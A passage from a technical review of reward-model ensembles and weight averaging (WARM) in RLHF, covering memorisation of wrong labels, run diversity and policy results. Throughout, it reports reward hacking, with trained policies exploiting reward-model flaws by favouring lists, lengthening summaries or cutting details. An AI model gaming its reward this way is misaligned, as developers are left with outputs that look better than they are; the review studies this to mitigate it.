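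Either the power of L exaggerates the effect, or the two runs memorised mostly the same pairs, leaving little for averaging to remove. Both are probably partly true. Transformers add each layer's output to a running total, so a feature can pass through most layers without being relearned in each. The runs also share their pretrained layers. The exponent should therefore count only the steps that a run has to change to use a cue, which may be one or two for many cues.

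### Simpler explanations

Averaged weights may memorise fewer wrong labels simply because they lie closer to the pretrained weights. Each run moves away from the pretrained weights partly in a direction common to all runs and partly in a direction of its own. Averaging keeps the common part and shrinks the rest. If the two parts are equally long and the runs' own directions are unrelated, the average of two runs lies 87% as far from the pretrained weights as each run does. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a 2020 result by Li and colleagues that large networks must move far from their starting weights to overfit wrong labels. Li and colleagues' networks started from random weights, so the result may apply less well to fine-tuning. If distance does explain the effect, a single run that stopped earlier would also memorise less.

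Another explanation is that averaging finds a flatter minimum, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. In *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2023) combined a running average of the weights from a single training run with altered copies of the training images and a sudden drop in the learning rate. With 40% of labels randomised, the combination raised accuracy from 82.7% to 92.2% on a ten-class image dataset and from 52.5% to 70.2% on a hundred-class one.

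All three measures contributed to those gains, so the share due to averaging is unclear. But with only one run, there are no independent runs whose cues could differ, so p² does not easily explain any benefit there. Kang and colleagues credit flatter minima and the influence of early weights, which had learned mostly from correct labels. Lin and colleagues argue that flatness fails to explain many experimental results on unfamiliar data.

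Weight averaging may simply act as mild regularisation, meaning that it restrains how closely a model fits its training data. A restrained model agrees less with swapped labels, agrees slightly less with correct training labels, and does as well or better on new pairs. Ramé and colleagues found this pattern across their four sets of pairs. The p² argument predicts it, but dropout or a shorter training run could also produce it.

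A suitable control would restrain the ensemble as much as the averaged model. Researchers could move each run's weights part of the way back towards the shared starting point and average the resulting scores, choosing the distance so that this ensemble fits the correctly labelled training pairs as well as the averaged model does. If the ensemble then agrees with as few swapped labels as the averaged model, restraint is enough to explain the result. If the averaged model still agrees with fewer, something about combining different runs must matter. Adding an average of late checkpoints from one run would help test for flatness, since it should lie in a flat region without containing any independent runs. Ramé and colleagues tried such an average with correct labels and found it less accurate than averaging separate runs, but did not report how many swapped labels it memorises.

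The researchers could then repeat the comparison with a different random 25% of labels swapped in each run. This would nearly guarantee that wrong cues differ between runs, so under the p² argument, averaged weights should have a larger advantage over the matched ensemble. If the advantage stayed the same, that would count against the explanation, even if averaged weights still memorised fewer wrong labels.

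## How the combined models are made to differ

Combining identical reward models gives the same result as using one of them, however many there are. They all give a response the same score, so averaging the scores changes nothing, and averaging their weights returns the same weights.

A prediction ensemble can use almost any difference between its members, as long as each is reasonably accurate. Weight averaging limits how much the runs can differ, because runs that drift too far apart lose linear mode connectivity, and their average can then be worse than any of them. The table lists the main ways to make runs differ, roughly from weakest to strongest.

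| What varies | Can the weights be averaged? | Do the runs learn from different wrong labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint within one run | Yes | No |
| Order of the data | Yes, with shared pretraining | No |
| Learning rate and dropout | Yes, within a mild range | No |
| SFT checkpoint at the start | Yes, with shared pretraining | No |
| Subset of labels or labellers | Probably, with shared pretraining | Yes |
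| Pretraining seed | Not in practice | No |
| Architecture | No | No |

The last column doesn't follow the order of strength. Two models with different architectures still learn from the same wrong labels if they train on the same preference pairs.

### Differences that weight averaging tolerates

Averaging checkpoints from a single run takes the least compute. Ramé and colleagues averaged checkpoints from 8,000 and 10,000 steps, but the resulting model was less accurate than one averaged from separate runs. They suggest that late checkpoints are too similar to each other, while early ones are less accurate. WARM therefore uses only the last checkpoint of each run.

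The order of the data can be the only difference between separate runs. Each update depends on the weights left by earlier updates, so two runs with differently shuffled data end with different weights. In a single pass, a wrong label near the end may also affect the final model more than one near the beginning, so the order could affect which mistakes the model retains. Over many passes that effect should mostly fade, since both runs see the same labels repeatedly.

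WARM also draws each run's learning rate from 0.00001, 0.00004 and 0.0001, and its dropout rate from 5% and 10%. Ramé and colleagues kept the variation mild to preserve linear mode connectivity. High learning rates can move models too far apart, as happened with some of the image classifiers that Wortsman and colleagues averaged. A higher learning rate may change how many wrong labels a run memorises, but it doesn't change which labels the run is trained on.

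The last source of variety in WARM is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint from which each reward model starts. SFT lasted 12,000 steps, and Ramé and colleagues started reward models from the checkpoints at steps 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000. They call this Baklava because the training paths fan out from one pretrained model and meet again at the average, forming a diamond like a piece of the pastry. It requires almost no extra training, since the developer has to do SFT anyway. The reward models all start with the same linear-probed output layer, although the features beneath it differ. Starting from too early a checkpoint would drastically reduce a reward model's accuracy.

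On out-of-distribution summaries, averaging helped more when the two models were more diverse, such as two runs that started from SFT steps 8,000 and 12,000. This is weak evidence for ranking the sources of diversity, because the published comparison includes only one pair of models per source and the accuracies are close. Ramé and colleagues did not report the memorisation results separately for each source, so it is unclear whether Baklava adds any protection against wrong labels.

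### Which runs to average

WARM averages the M most accurate of ten reward models. Ramé and colleagues compared this rule with adding the models in random order and from worst to best. Adding them from best to worst was reliable, although all the averages were between about 75% and 77% accurate. Selecting by accuracy keeps out bad runs but doesn't account for how much the runs differ, so the average would include two accurate models even if they made the same mistakes.

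Using all ten models instead of the best six delayed reward hacking but did not raise the policy's peak performance. Ramé and colleagues speculate that the peak did not rise because the last four models were less accurate. Their p² argument suggests that four models as good as the first six would also have added little, since six runs already give 83% of the predicted difference from an ensemble and ten give 90%.

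### Reordering wrong labels or splitting them

In WARM, as in Coste and colleagues' ensembles, every run trains on every swapped pair. Shuffling only changes when in training a run reaches each wrong label.

Giving each run different pairs avoids this. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) randomly gave each pair a weight of 2 or 0, separately for every model, and kept those weights throughout training. Each model therefore learned from a random half of the data, and each wrong label reached about half of the models.

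Suppose that 30% of swapped pairs are so easy to memorise that any model that trains on them does so. Such a model scores the worse response 2 points higher, and in all other cases the models score the better response 2 points higher. An ensemble of five models then gives these results:

- If all five models train on all the pairs, the mean score is wrong on 30% of the swapped pairs.
- If each model trains on a random half, the mean is wrong only when at least three models saw an easy pair, which happens half the time. The share falls to 15%.
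- If each model trains on a separate fifth, only one model sees each wrong label and the other four outvote it. The mean is then right on every swapped pair.

Under the p² argument, weight averaging should benefit even more than ensembling. If one run in five learns a cue, the cue keeps 20% of its strength in an ensemble but only 4% in the averaged model. The GPT-2 experiment by Zaman and colleagues is consistent with this, since merging mainly removed the memory of articles that only one model had seen.

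Splitting the dataset leaves each model with less data. A model trained on a fifth of the pairs will rank more new pairs wrongly, so the perfect score in the last case is too optimistic. Splitting makes most sense when the dataset is large enough for each part to train a good reward model.

Random splitting also separates errors into different subsets only if they are scattered through the data. If most labellers pick longer answers without reading them, models trained on any subset will learn the same length bias. Splitting by labeller can isolate one person's habits, such as always choosing bulleted lists, but not a habit that most labellers share. Ramé and colleagues did not test this kind of split.

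### Whether disagreement shows where the errors are

Gleave and Irving wanted to know whether the models in an ensemble disagree most on the pairs that they get wrong, which would help a developer decide what to label next. They gave each model a new random output layer and fine-tuned the whole network on comparisons of summaries. They then used the ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons for labelling from a pool of 92,858, but choosing the pairs on which the models disagreed most was no better than choosing at random. They did not measure memorisation.

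That result could have several causes, so they ran a second test in which they knew the correct probabilities. They trained an "oracle" model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then drew new labels from those predictions, so a pair the oracle put at 70% for A would get the label B 30% of the time. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. The correlation rose modestly with more or larger models.

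Giving each model its own half of the data tended to raise the correlation, but the difference was not significant. This is disappointing because these labels contained the kind of scattered contradictions that splitting should separate. The experiment did not test whether splitting makes the average score more accurate, which it could do even without making the models' disagreement a better guide to errors.

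Gleave and Irving suspect that the models were too similar because they all started from one pretrained network. They conjecture a basic trade-off, in which staying close to the pretrained weights lets fine-tuning work well with little data but also keeps the models alike. If they are right, shared pretraining has a drawback for prediction ensembles too, even though these ensembles can work without it.

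Disagreement can also be large without being informative. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) compared ten reward models trained on the same preference data. On each of four sets of benchmark responses, the median variance of the ten scores for a response was above 3.8, a standard deviation of about 2 points. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses also varied widely across models, so the models differed by more than a constant offset.

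The ten models shared almost everything, although the paper describes them as independently trained. Banerjee and colleagues first trained one reward model built on Gemma-2B, a small Google language model. They then added nine output layers, froze the rest of the network and trained only the ten output layers, which have 2,048 weights each. Because these layers trained together in one network, all ten received the same pairs in the same order.

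Banerjee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to limited data and the randomness of training. Much of it may be left over from the layers' random starting weights. With frozen features, the loss has no separate minima for different layers to settle into, so longer training should bring them together. But training lasted only 2,060 steps at a learning rate of at most 0.00001, enough to move each weight by roughly 0.02. Disagreement of this kind does not help separate wrong labels from correct ones.

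Ensembles built on a frozen network are still used because they take little compute to train. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for choosing which responses to label, trains several small networks on the features of one frozen language model. It uses the spread of their scores to set upper and lower bounds on each response's reward. Any flaw in the frozen features affects every score. In *RewardUQ*'s comparisons, starting from fine-tuned base models improved accuracy, but no method of estimating uncertainty was best in every case.

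### Five pretrained models instead of one

Reward models trained on different preference labels can still share the same pretraining. In Anthropic's early assistant project, researchers trained two reward models on separate preference pairs, optimised a policy against one and used the other to check the result. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both models had the same pretraining data, so the check may have missed errors the two models shared.

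To measure how much differences in pretraining matter, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes. The five versions differed only in their random seed, a number that determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Some of their ensembles combined five fine-tuning runs of one pretrained model, and others combined one run from each of the five pretrained models.

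The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on comparisons of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when choosing the best of 64 new summaries. Two models with the same pretraining made the same choice 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models with different pretraining.

Shared pretraining can hide much of a reward model's overrating of the summaries it chooses. A reward model gave its chosen summaries an average score of 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining gave them 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. The apparent overrating is therefore only 0.25 points when measured against models with the same pretraining, but 0.53 against models with different pretraining. The real overrating could be larger than 0.53, because all these models learned from the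 same labels.

The next table shows how often the response chosen by best-of-N selection beat an ordinary response from the SFT checkpoint. A larger T5 reward model judged the responses, and each ensemble used the mean of its members' scores.

| Task | Parameters | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
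| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpful dialogue, best of 32 | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpful dialogue, best of 32 | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpful dialogue, best of 32 | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Different pretraining helped in every row, but on dialogue with the largest models, different fine-tuning seeds already gave most of the gain. The judge had been trained on the same preference data as the models it was judging, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the test for the largest models using PaLM 2, which had not been trained on that data. Different pretraining again did better on summaries, but there was no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble on dialogue. Both kinds beat single models on both tasks.

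Under reinforcement learning, varying the pretraining seed mattered most when the reward models were small. On dialogue with a weak KL penalty (0.025), the policy trained against a single 220-million-parameter reward model received an average score of −0.35 from the larger T5 model used as a judge. The score was 0.04 with five fine-tuning seeds and 1.22 with five pretraining seeds. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the three scores were 2.32, 2.48 and 2.55. Win rates judged by PaLM 2 fell as the policies moved further from their starting point, showing more reward hacking than the T5 scores. This suggests that the T5 judge shared some of the errors the policies were exploiting.

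Weight averaging can't use the variety that comes from different pretraining, and this variety doesn't separate label errors either. The five models may fit a wrong label through different features, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not test this, and nobody knows which human labels in their data were wrong.

### Errors that all five shared

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles still failed when they combined five different pretrained models, and the failures were visible in the policies' responses. They trained policies against the mean of five 770-million-parameter reward models and against each of the five separately, then compared the responses with those in the training data.

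On dialogue, the policy trained against the ensemble came to answer in lists about 50% of the time, as did the policies trained against three of the individual reward models. In the preference data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses, so a simple preference for lists among the labellers can't explain the increase. The reward models must have learned something else that favours lists in new responses.

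On Reddit posts, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. The labels can explain this case, because labellers slightly favoured longer summaries and ones that copied more. The policy exaggerated both traits far beyond anything in the data.

The third task was to write factually consistent news summaries. Its reward models were trained on labels that say whether one text follows from another, not on preference pairs. The summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong. Ensembles helped little on this task, whether or not their members shared pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues conjecture that shortening summaries is such a simple way to raise the score that it works on every reward model.

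Eisenstein and colleagues also suggest a general reason for these failures. The models in an ensemble tend to disagree about cases that are hard to classify, but they can be wrongly confident about cases far from their training data. As a policy keeps raising its score, it moves towards these unfamiliar cases, where all the models may extend the same pattern too far. Eisenstein and colleagues are therefore less optimistic than Coste and colleagues that ensembles can eliminate reward hacking.

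### Different architectures

Models with different architectures can also have different strengths. For *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues trained two reward models, each on a different base model that handles both images and text, and averaged their scores. They then added a third, built on a text-only language model.

| Reward model | Image benchmarks | Text benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 81.0% | 74.8% |
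| InternVL3 | 78.1% | 81.1% |
| Mean of both | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Mean of both, with the text-only Qwen3 model added | 82.6% | 82.7% |

On images, the mean beat both InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL. On text, it was slightly worse than InternVL3 alone, because the much weaker Qwen2.5-VL was weighted equally. Adding the text-only model more than made up for this. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more diverse ensembles do better, but the third model may have helped simply because it was good at text. They did not report its accuracy in the same table.

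Their final ensemble was less varied, combining reward models built on Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, two versions from the same family. On VL-Reward Bench, a test with images, these scored 78.5% and 82.2% separately and 84.4% together. Averaging two training runs of the same model might have produced some of that gain, so a fair test of mixed architectures would include that comparison. Both models were also trained on the same 2.8 million preference pairs, including all the wrong labels.

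## What the difference means for the trained policy

Wrong labels matter to a developer mainly because they affect the policy, and the evidence on that effect seems to conflict. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles produced better policies when a quarter of the labels were swapped, while Ramé and colleagues say that ensembles fail to make reward models robust to such labels. Both can be right because they use "robust" differently.

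### Two meanings of robustness

Ramé and colleagues consider a reward model robust if it doesn't reproduce the wrong labels in its training data. They tested this by counting how often a model agreed with swapped labels. Coste and colleagues consider a reward model robust if optimising a policy against it produces good responses.

Whether a reward model memorises swapped labels is separate from whether it misleads the policy trained against it. A reward model could store all its training pairs in a lookup table, return the recorded preference for those pairs, and score every other response perfectly. It would agree with every swapped label, but it would not mislead a policy that answers new prompts. A reward model that scores only length has memorised no pairs, but a policy trained against it would write longer and longer answers.

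Real reward models fall between these extremes. If the runs pick up different odd phrases from the swapped pairs, averaging their scores can help on new responses even if the ensemble still ranks many of the swapped pairs wrongly. That would explain why Coste and colleagues' policies improved. Ramé and colleagues object to ensembles only over memorisation, and they credit them with more reliable scores on unfamiliar responses and less reward hacking.

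Ramé and colleagues argue that less memorisation should lead to a better policy. If a reward model has memorised odd details, its score can jump between two nearly identical responses, and reinforcement learning has trouble with a reward that changes abruptly. Averaged weights should rely less on such details and give smoother scores. This is plausible, but they cite earlier theory for it and don't measure smoothness, so the argument depends on their policy experiments.

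### Best-of-N selection

The experiments again used the task of summarising Reddit posts, with two measures of quality. The first was a win rate from pairwise comparisons by PaLM-L, the language model that had labelled the training pairs. The second was a score from a "control" reward model, which was larger than the reward models under test and pretrained separately. It ranked 80.1% of the out-of-distribution pairs correctly, compared with about 76% for the smaller models. No policy was optimised against the control model, so a falling control score is a sign of reward hacking.

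For best-of-N selection, one policy generated 8 summaries for each of 15,000 posts, and another, built on T5, generated 1,000 summaries for each of 1,000 posts. The summaries that WARM selected beat randomly chosen ones up to 92.5% of the time. Every reward model tested beat random choice comfortably, so direct comparisons with WARM are more informative. No alternative won half its comparisons against six-model WARM. The weakest alternative won about 38% at its lowest point when the labels were correct, and about 30% when a quarter of them were swapped.

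The control scores also suggest that combining models helps more when the labels are worse. In another test, Ramé and colleagues had the control model label the training pairs, so the labels and the judge agreed completely. The table shows WARM's largest lead over the best single reward model for the T5 policy, read from their plots. The control scores ranged from about 3 to 7.

| Source of the training labels | WARM's largest lead |
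|---|---|
| Control model | About 0.13 |
| PaLM-L | About 0.35 |
| PaLM-L, with 25% swapped | About 0.6 |

Ramé and colleagues caution that labelling with the control model also changed how much the runs differed, which may explain part of the gap between the first two rows. The trend isn't evidence that weight averaging is better than ensembles, since Coste and colleagues found the same trend with averaged ensemble scores.

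The two methods are harder to compare fairly because the ensemble contained only two models. If it is compared with six-model WARM, a difference in results could come from the method or from the number of models. Going from two models to six would cut the run-specific part of an ensemble's error variance from a half to a sixth of a single model's, so a six-model ensemble should also have improved.

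With two models each, WARM still had a higher control score than the ensemble, both with and without swapped labels, but the difference was probably small. In one test with correct labels, where the two models started from different SFT checkpoints, neither method beat the best single model by more than about 0.2 points for the T5 policy or 0.08 for the other. WARM's lead over the ensemble is very unlikely to have been larger than that.

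Weight averaging did not undo the damage from the swapped labels either. For the policy that wrote eight summaries per post, the highest control score any method reached was about 5.8 with correct labels and between 5.0 and 5.5 with swapped ones.

### Reinforcement learning

In their reinforcement learning experiments, Ramé and colleagues used a variant of REINFORCE, an algorithm simpler than PPO, to train policies against single reward models, a two-model ensemble and WARM. Some policies reached a KL divergence of about 1,000. This is far higher than best-of-N selection reaches and leaves much more room for reward hacking.

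With correct labels, the best policy was trained for 3,500 steps using WARM with six models. It beat the SFT checkpoint in 99.8% of comparisons and a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the most accurate single reward model in 79.4%.

The 79.4% win rate depends on which checkpoints are compared. When Ramé and colleagues compared the two kinds of policy after equal numbers of training steps, WARM's win rate ranged from about 20% to about 80%, depending on the strength of the KL penalty and the length of training. The single-model policy was therefore well ahead at some points. One possible reason is that averaging narrows the gaps between scores wherever the runs disagree, so the WARM policy learns more slowly at first.

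The plots against KL divergence suggest that WARM does more than slow the policy down, which on its own would only postpone reward hacking. At the same KL divergence from the starting point, WARM's policies had higher control scores, and merging six models did better than merging two. A policy that was only slower should follow the same curve and take longer, much as policies trained with a KL penalty did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

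The difference between two-model WARM and a two-model ensemble is also clearer in policy training than in best-of-N selection. Policies trained against the ensemble still collapsed early, and their control scores were well below those of policies trained against WARM. This is the best evidence that weight averaging can produce a better policy than score averaging with the same number of models.

The 99.8% and 79.4% figures are for correct labels only. With 25% of the labels swapped, WARM again came out ahead in control score, but Ramé and colleagues reported no win rates for reinforcement learning. They also raised the KL coefficient from 0.003 with correct labels to 0.01 with swapped ones, so their main plots can't show how much harm the swaps did.

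Another set of runs, with correct labels and the 0.01 setting, allows a rough comparison. The highest control score for any policy was just over 10 with correct labels and between 7 and 8 with swapped ones. Part of the difference may be due to training length, since the runs with correct labels lasted up to about 17,500 steps and those with swapped labels lasted 10,000. Still, weight averaging with swapped labels did not come close to producing a policy as good as the one trained with correct labels.

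Swapping labels shrinks the score gaps, so the same penalty coefficient has a stronger effect. With a quarter of the labels swapped, the penalty is about 2.6 times as large relative to the score gap for a 90–10 preference. The policies trained on swapped labels reached a KL divergence of only about 175, compared with about 700 for the others, so some of their lower scores may come from moving less from the starting policy rather than from reward hacking.

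Ramé and colleagues found that WARM worked best with a weaker KL penalty than a single reward model needs, since its policy can move further from its starting point before its control score falls. Coste and colleagues' ensembles also worked with a much weaker penalty, so both methods let the developer train the policy somewhat further from that point.

All these results come from one summarisation task, small reward models and an AI judge, PaLM-L, that also supplied the labels. Using the same judge is a fair way to test whether a policy produces summaries the labeller prefers. But if PaLM-L overrates a certain kind of summary, a policy that learned to exploit that bias would still score well.

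### Tests by other researchers

Two of the later comparisons with ensembles use reward models trained on Anthropic's dialogues, where the labels are especially inconsistent, although none of the later comparisons deliberately swaps labels. If resistance to inconsistent labels gave weight averaging a large advantage, that advantage should appear in those two comparisons.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) introduces a rival method, InfoRM, which limits how much information a reward model's internal representation keeps about a response beyond what helps predict the preference. The experiments used four base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of prompts, two of them about safety. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with those of a policy trained with InfoRM. The table shows InfoRM's percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses, averaged over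 the four prompt sets, so a smaller number means the other policy did better against InfoRM.

| Base model | Single reward model | Ensemble, mean | Ensemble, minimum | Ensemble, mean minus penalty | WARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 50 | 36 | 27 | 33 | 44 |
| Llama3-8B | 44 | 32 | 29 | 35 | 42 |
| Mistral-7B | 61 | 21 | 37 | 30 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 22 | 31 | 31 | 42 |

By this measure, WARM did better than a single reward model in 13 of the 16 combinations of base model and prompt set, but worse than each of the three ensembles in all 16.

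Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, found a different ranking. Their method penalises a policy for changes in how much its last layer shrinks the signal passing through it. They compared each of the other policies built on Llama3-8B with one trained by this method, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Prompts | Lead over the mean ensemble | Lead over WARM |
|---|---|---|
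| Anthropic, helpfulness | 55 | 45 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 55 | 42 |
| AlpacaFarm instructions | 41 | 34 |
| Reddit summaries | 32 | 20 |

WARM beat the mean ensemble on all four sets. It did better than the minimum and the disagreement penalty on two sets and worse on the other two.

The InfoRM experiments also used the first three sets of prompts, with the same base model and preference data from the same source, but there the mean ensemble did better than WARM. The ranking therefore seems to depend on details such as which runs the researchers combined and how they tuned each method, or on chance. In both cases the researchers were testing WARM and the ensembles as baselines for a method of their own, so they had little reason to get the best out of either.

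The KL penalty sometimes made a bigger difference than how the models were combined. On the safety prompts in the InfoRM experiments, a single reward model with a KL penalty did better than WARM and all three ensembles for every base model. With Llama2-7B on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, for example, InfoRM led the single model with the penalty by 6 points and WARM by 46. But on the helpfulness prompts, WARM did better than the single model with the penalty for all four base models.

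*UMM-RM* describes a method that averages weights within a single training run. It copies parts of an SFT checkpoint into eight "experts", one of which is always active while the others take turns. After training on preference pairs, it merges the experts into an ordinary network, with weights adjusted on 1,000 of those pairs. In PPO with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the versions trained with four or six experts taking turns generally got higher gold scores than ensembles of four models or WARM with three. Training took about two hours, compared with four for the ensemble.

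These results are weak evidence against WARM. It had only three runs, which differed in learning rate, and the direct comparisons of finished policies left it out. The baselines were also poor. In a separate accuracy test, the ordinary reward model ranked only 44.6% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing.

Wolf and colleagues compared the two methods over repeated rounds of RLHF and found that increasing the size of the reward models from 70 to 160 million parameters helped ensembles the most, whether they used the mean or the minimum of their members' scores. A gold model provided all the labels, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of wrong labels, but it does give a reason not to draw conclusions about large reward models from tiny ones.

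At least one major developer, Google DeepMind, has used WARM in a released model. According to its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), reinforcement learning for Gemma 3, a family of open models with up to 27 billion parameters, used an improved version of the method. The weight-averaged reward models were trained on human feedback, while rewards for code were based on execution results and rewards for mathematics on known answers. So Google DeepMind found WARM practical at a larger scale and outside summarisation. The report's ablations, which test the effect of individual design choices, cover the architecture and vision, so they don't measure how much WARM contributed. The report also dates from early 2025, so it doesn't show what developers use in late 2026.

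### Biases that every run learns

As Ramé and colleagues acknowledge, WARM is likely to keep a length bias that every run has learned. Combining models can even make such a bias worse in the policy.

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts: true quality, with a variance of 1; an error shared across runs, such as a length bias, with a variance of 0.25; and a run-specific error, with a variance of 0.75. The reward model picks the highest-scoring of eight responses, whose score is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. Each part contributes to that gain in proportion to its variance. The table shows the result of averaging the scores of several runs. Averaged weights should behave similarly as long as they approximate the ensemble.

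| Runs combined | Gain in true quality | Gain from shared error | Gain from run-specific error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| No limit | 1.27 | 0.32 | 0 |

Combining models removes the run-specific error, so selection acts more strongly on everything that remains, including true quality and the length bias. Both rise by about a quarter, so the selected responses are better and longer than those a single reward model would have picked.

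This is consistent with the failures that Eisenstein and colleagues saw, in which policies trained against an ensemble adopted lists and long summaries much like policies trained against single models. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that when a bias was correlated with quality in the preference data, a policy trained against a weight-averaged reward model learned to show the bias in nearly every response.

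The usual checks can also miss such a bias. If PaLM-L is biased toward long summaries, a policy that exploits length will win more of the comparisons PaLM-L judges, and a control model that learned the same bias will also score the policy higher. Counting words is a better test, but the developer must first suspect that length is the problem.

If a developer knows about a bias, correcting it directly may work as well as combining models. On Reddit summaries, the policy trained with Miao and colleagues' method led one trained against a single reward model by 53 points. A length penalty reduced that lead to 24 points, compared with leads of 20 over WARM and 32 over the mean ensemble. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, where longer answers may be more useful, the penalty helped much less. It reduced the lead from 69 points to 60, while the lead over WARM was 45. A developer could also use both,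 since a length penalty targets an error that all the runs share and WARM mainly reduces errors that they don't share.

Ramé and colleagues suggest two other remedies but tried neither. One is to retrain only the output layer, which can help if the developer has some pairs in which length doesn't predict the better response. The other is to penalise a reward model during training for relying on features whose link to the label changes from one part of the data to another. This could reduce a length bias that only some labellers have, but not one that all of them share to the same degree, because the link between length and the label would then be the same throughout the data.
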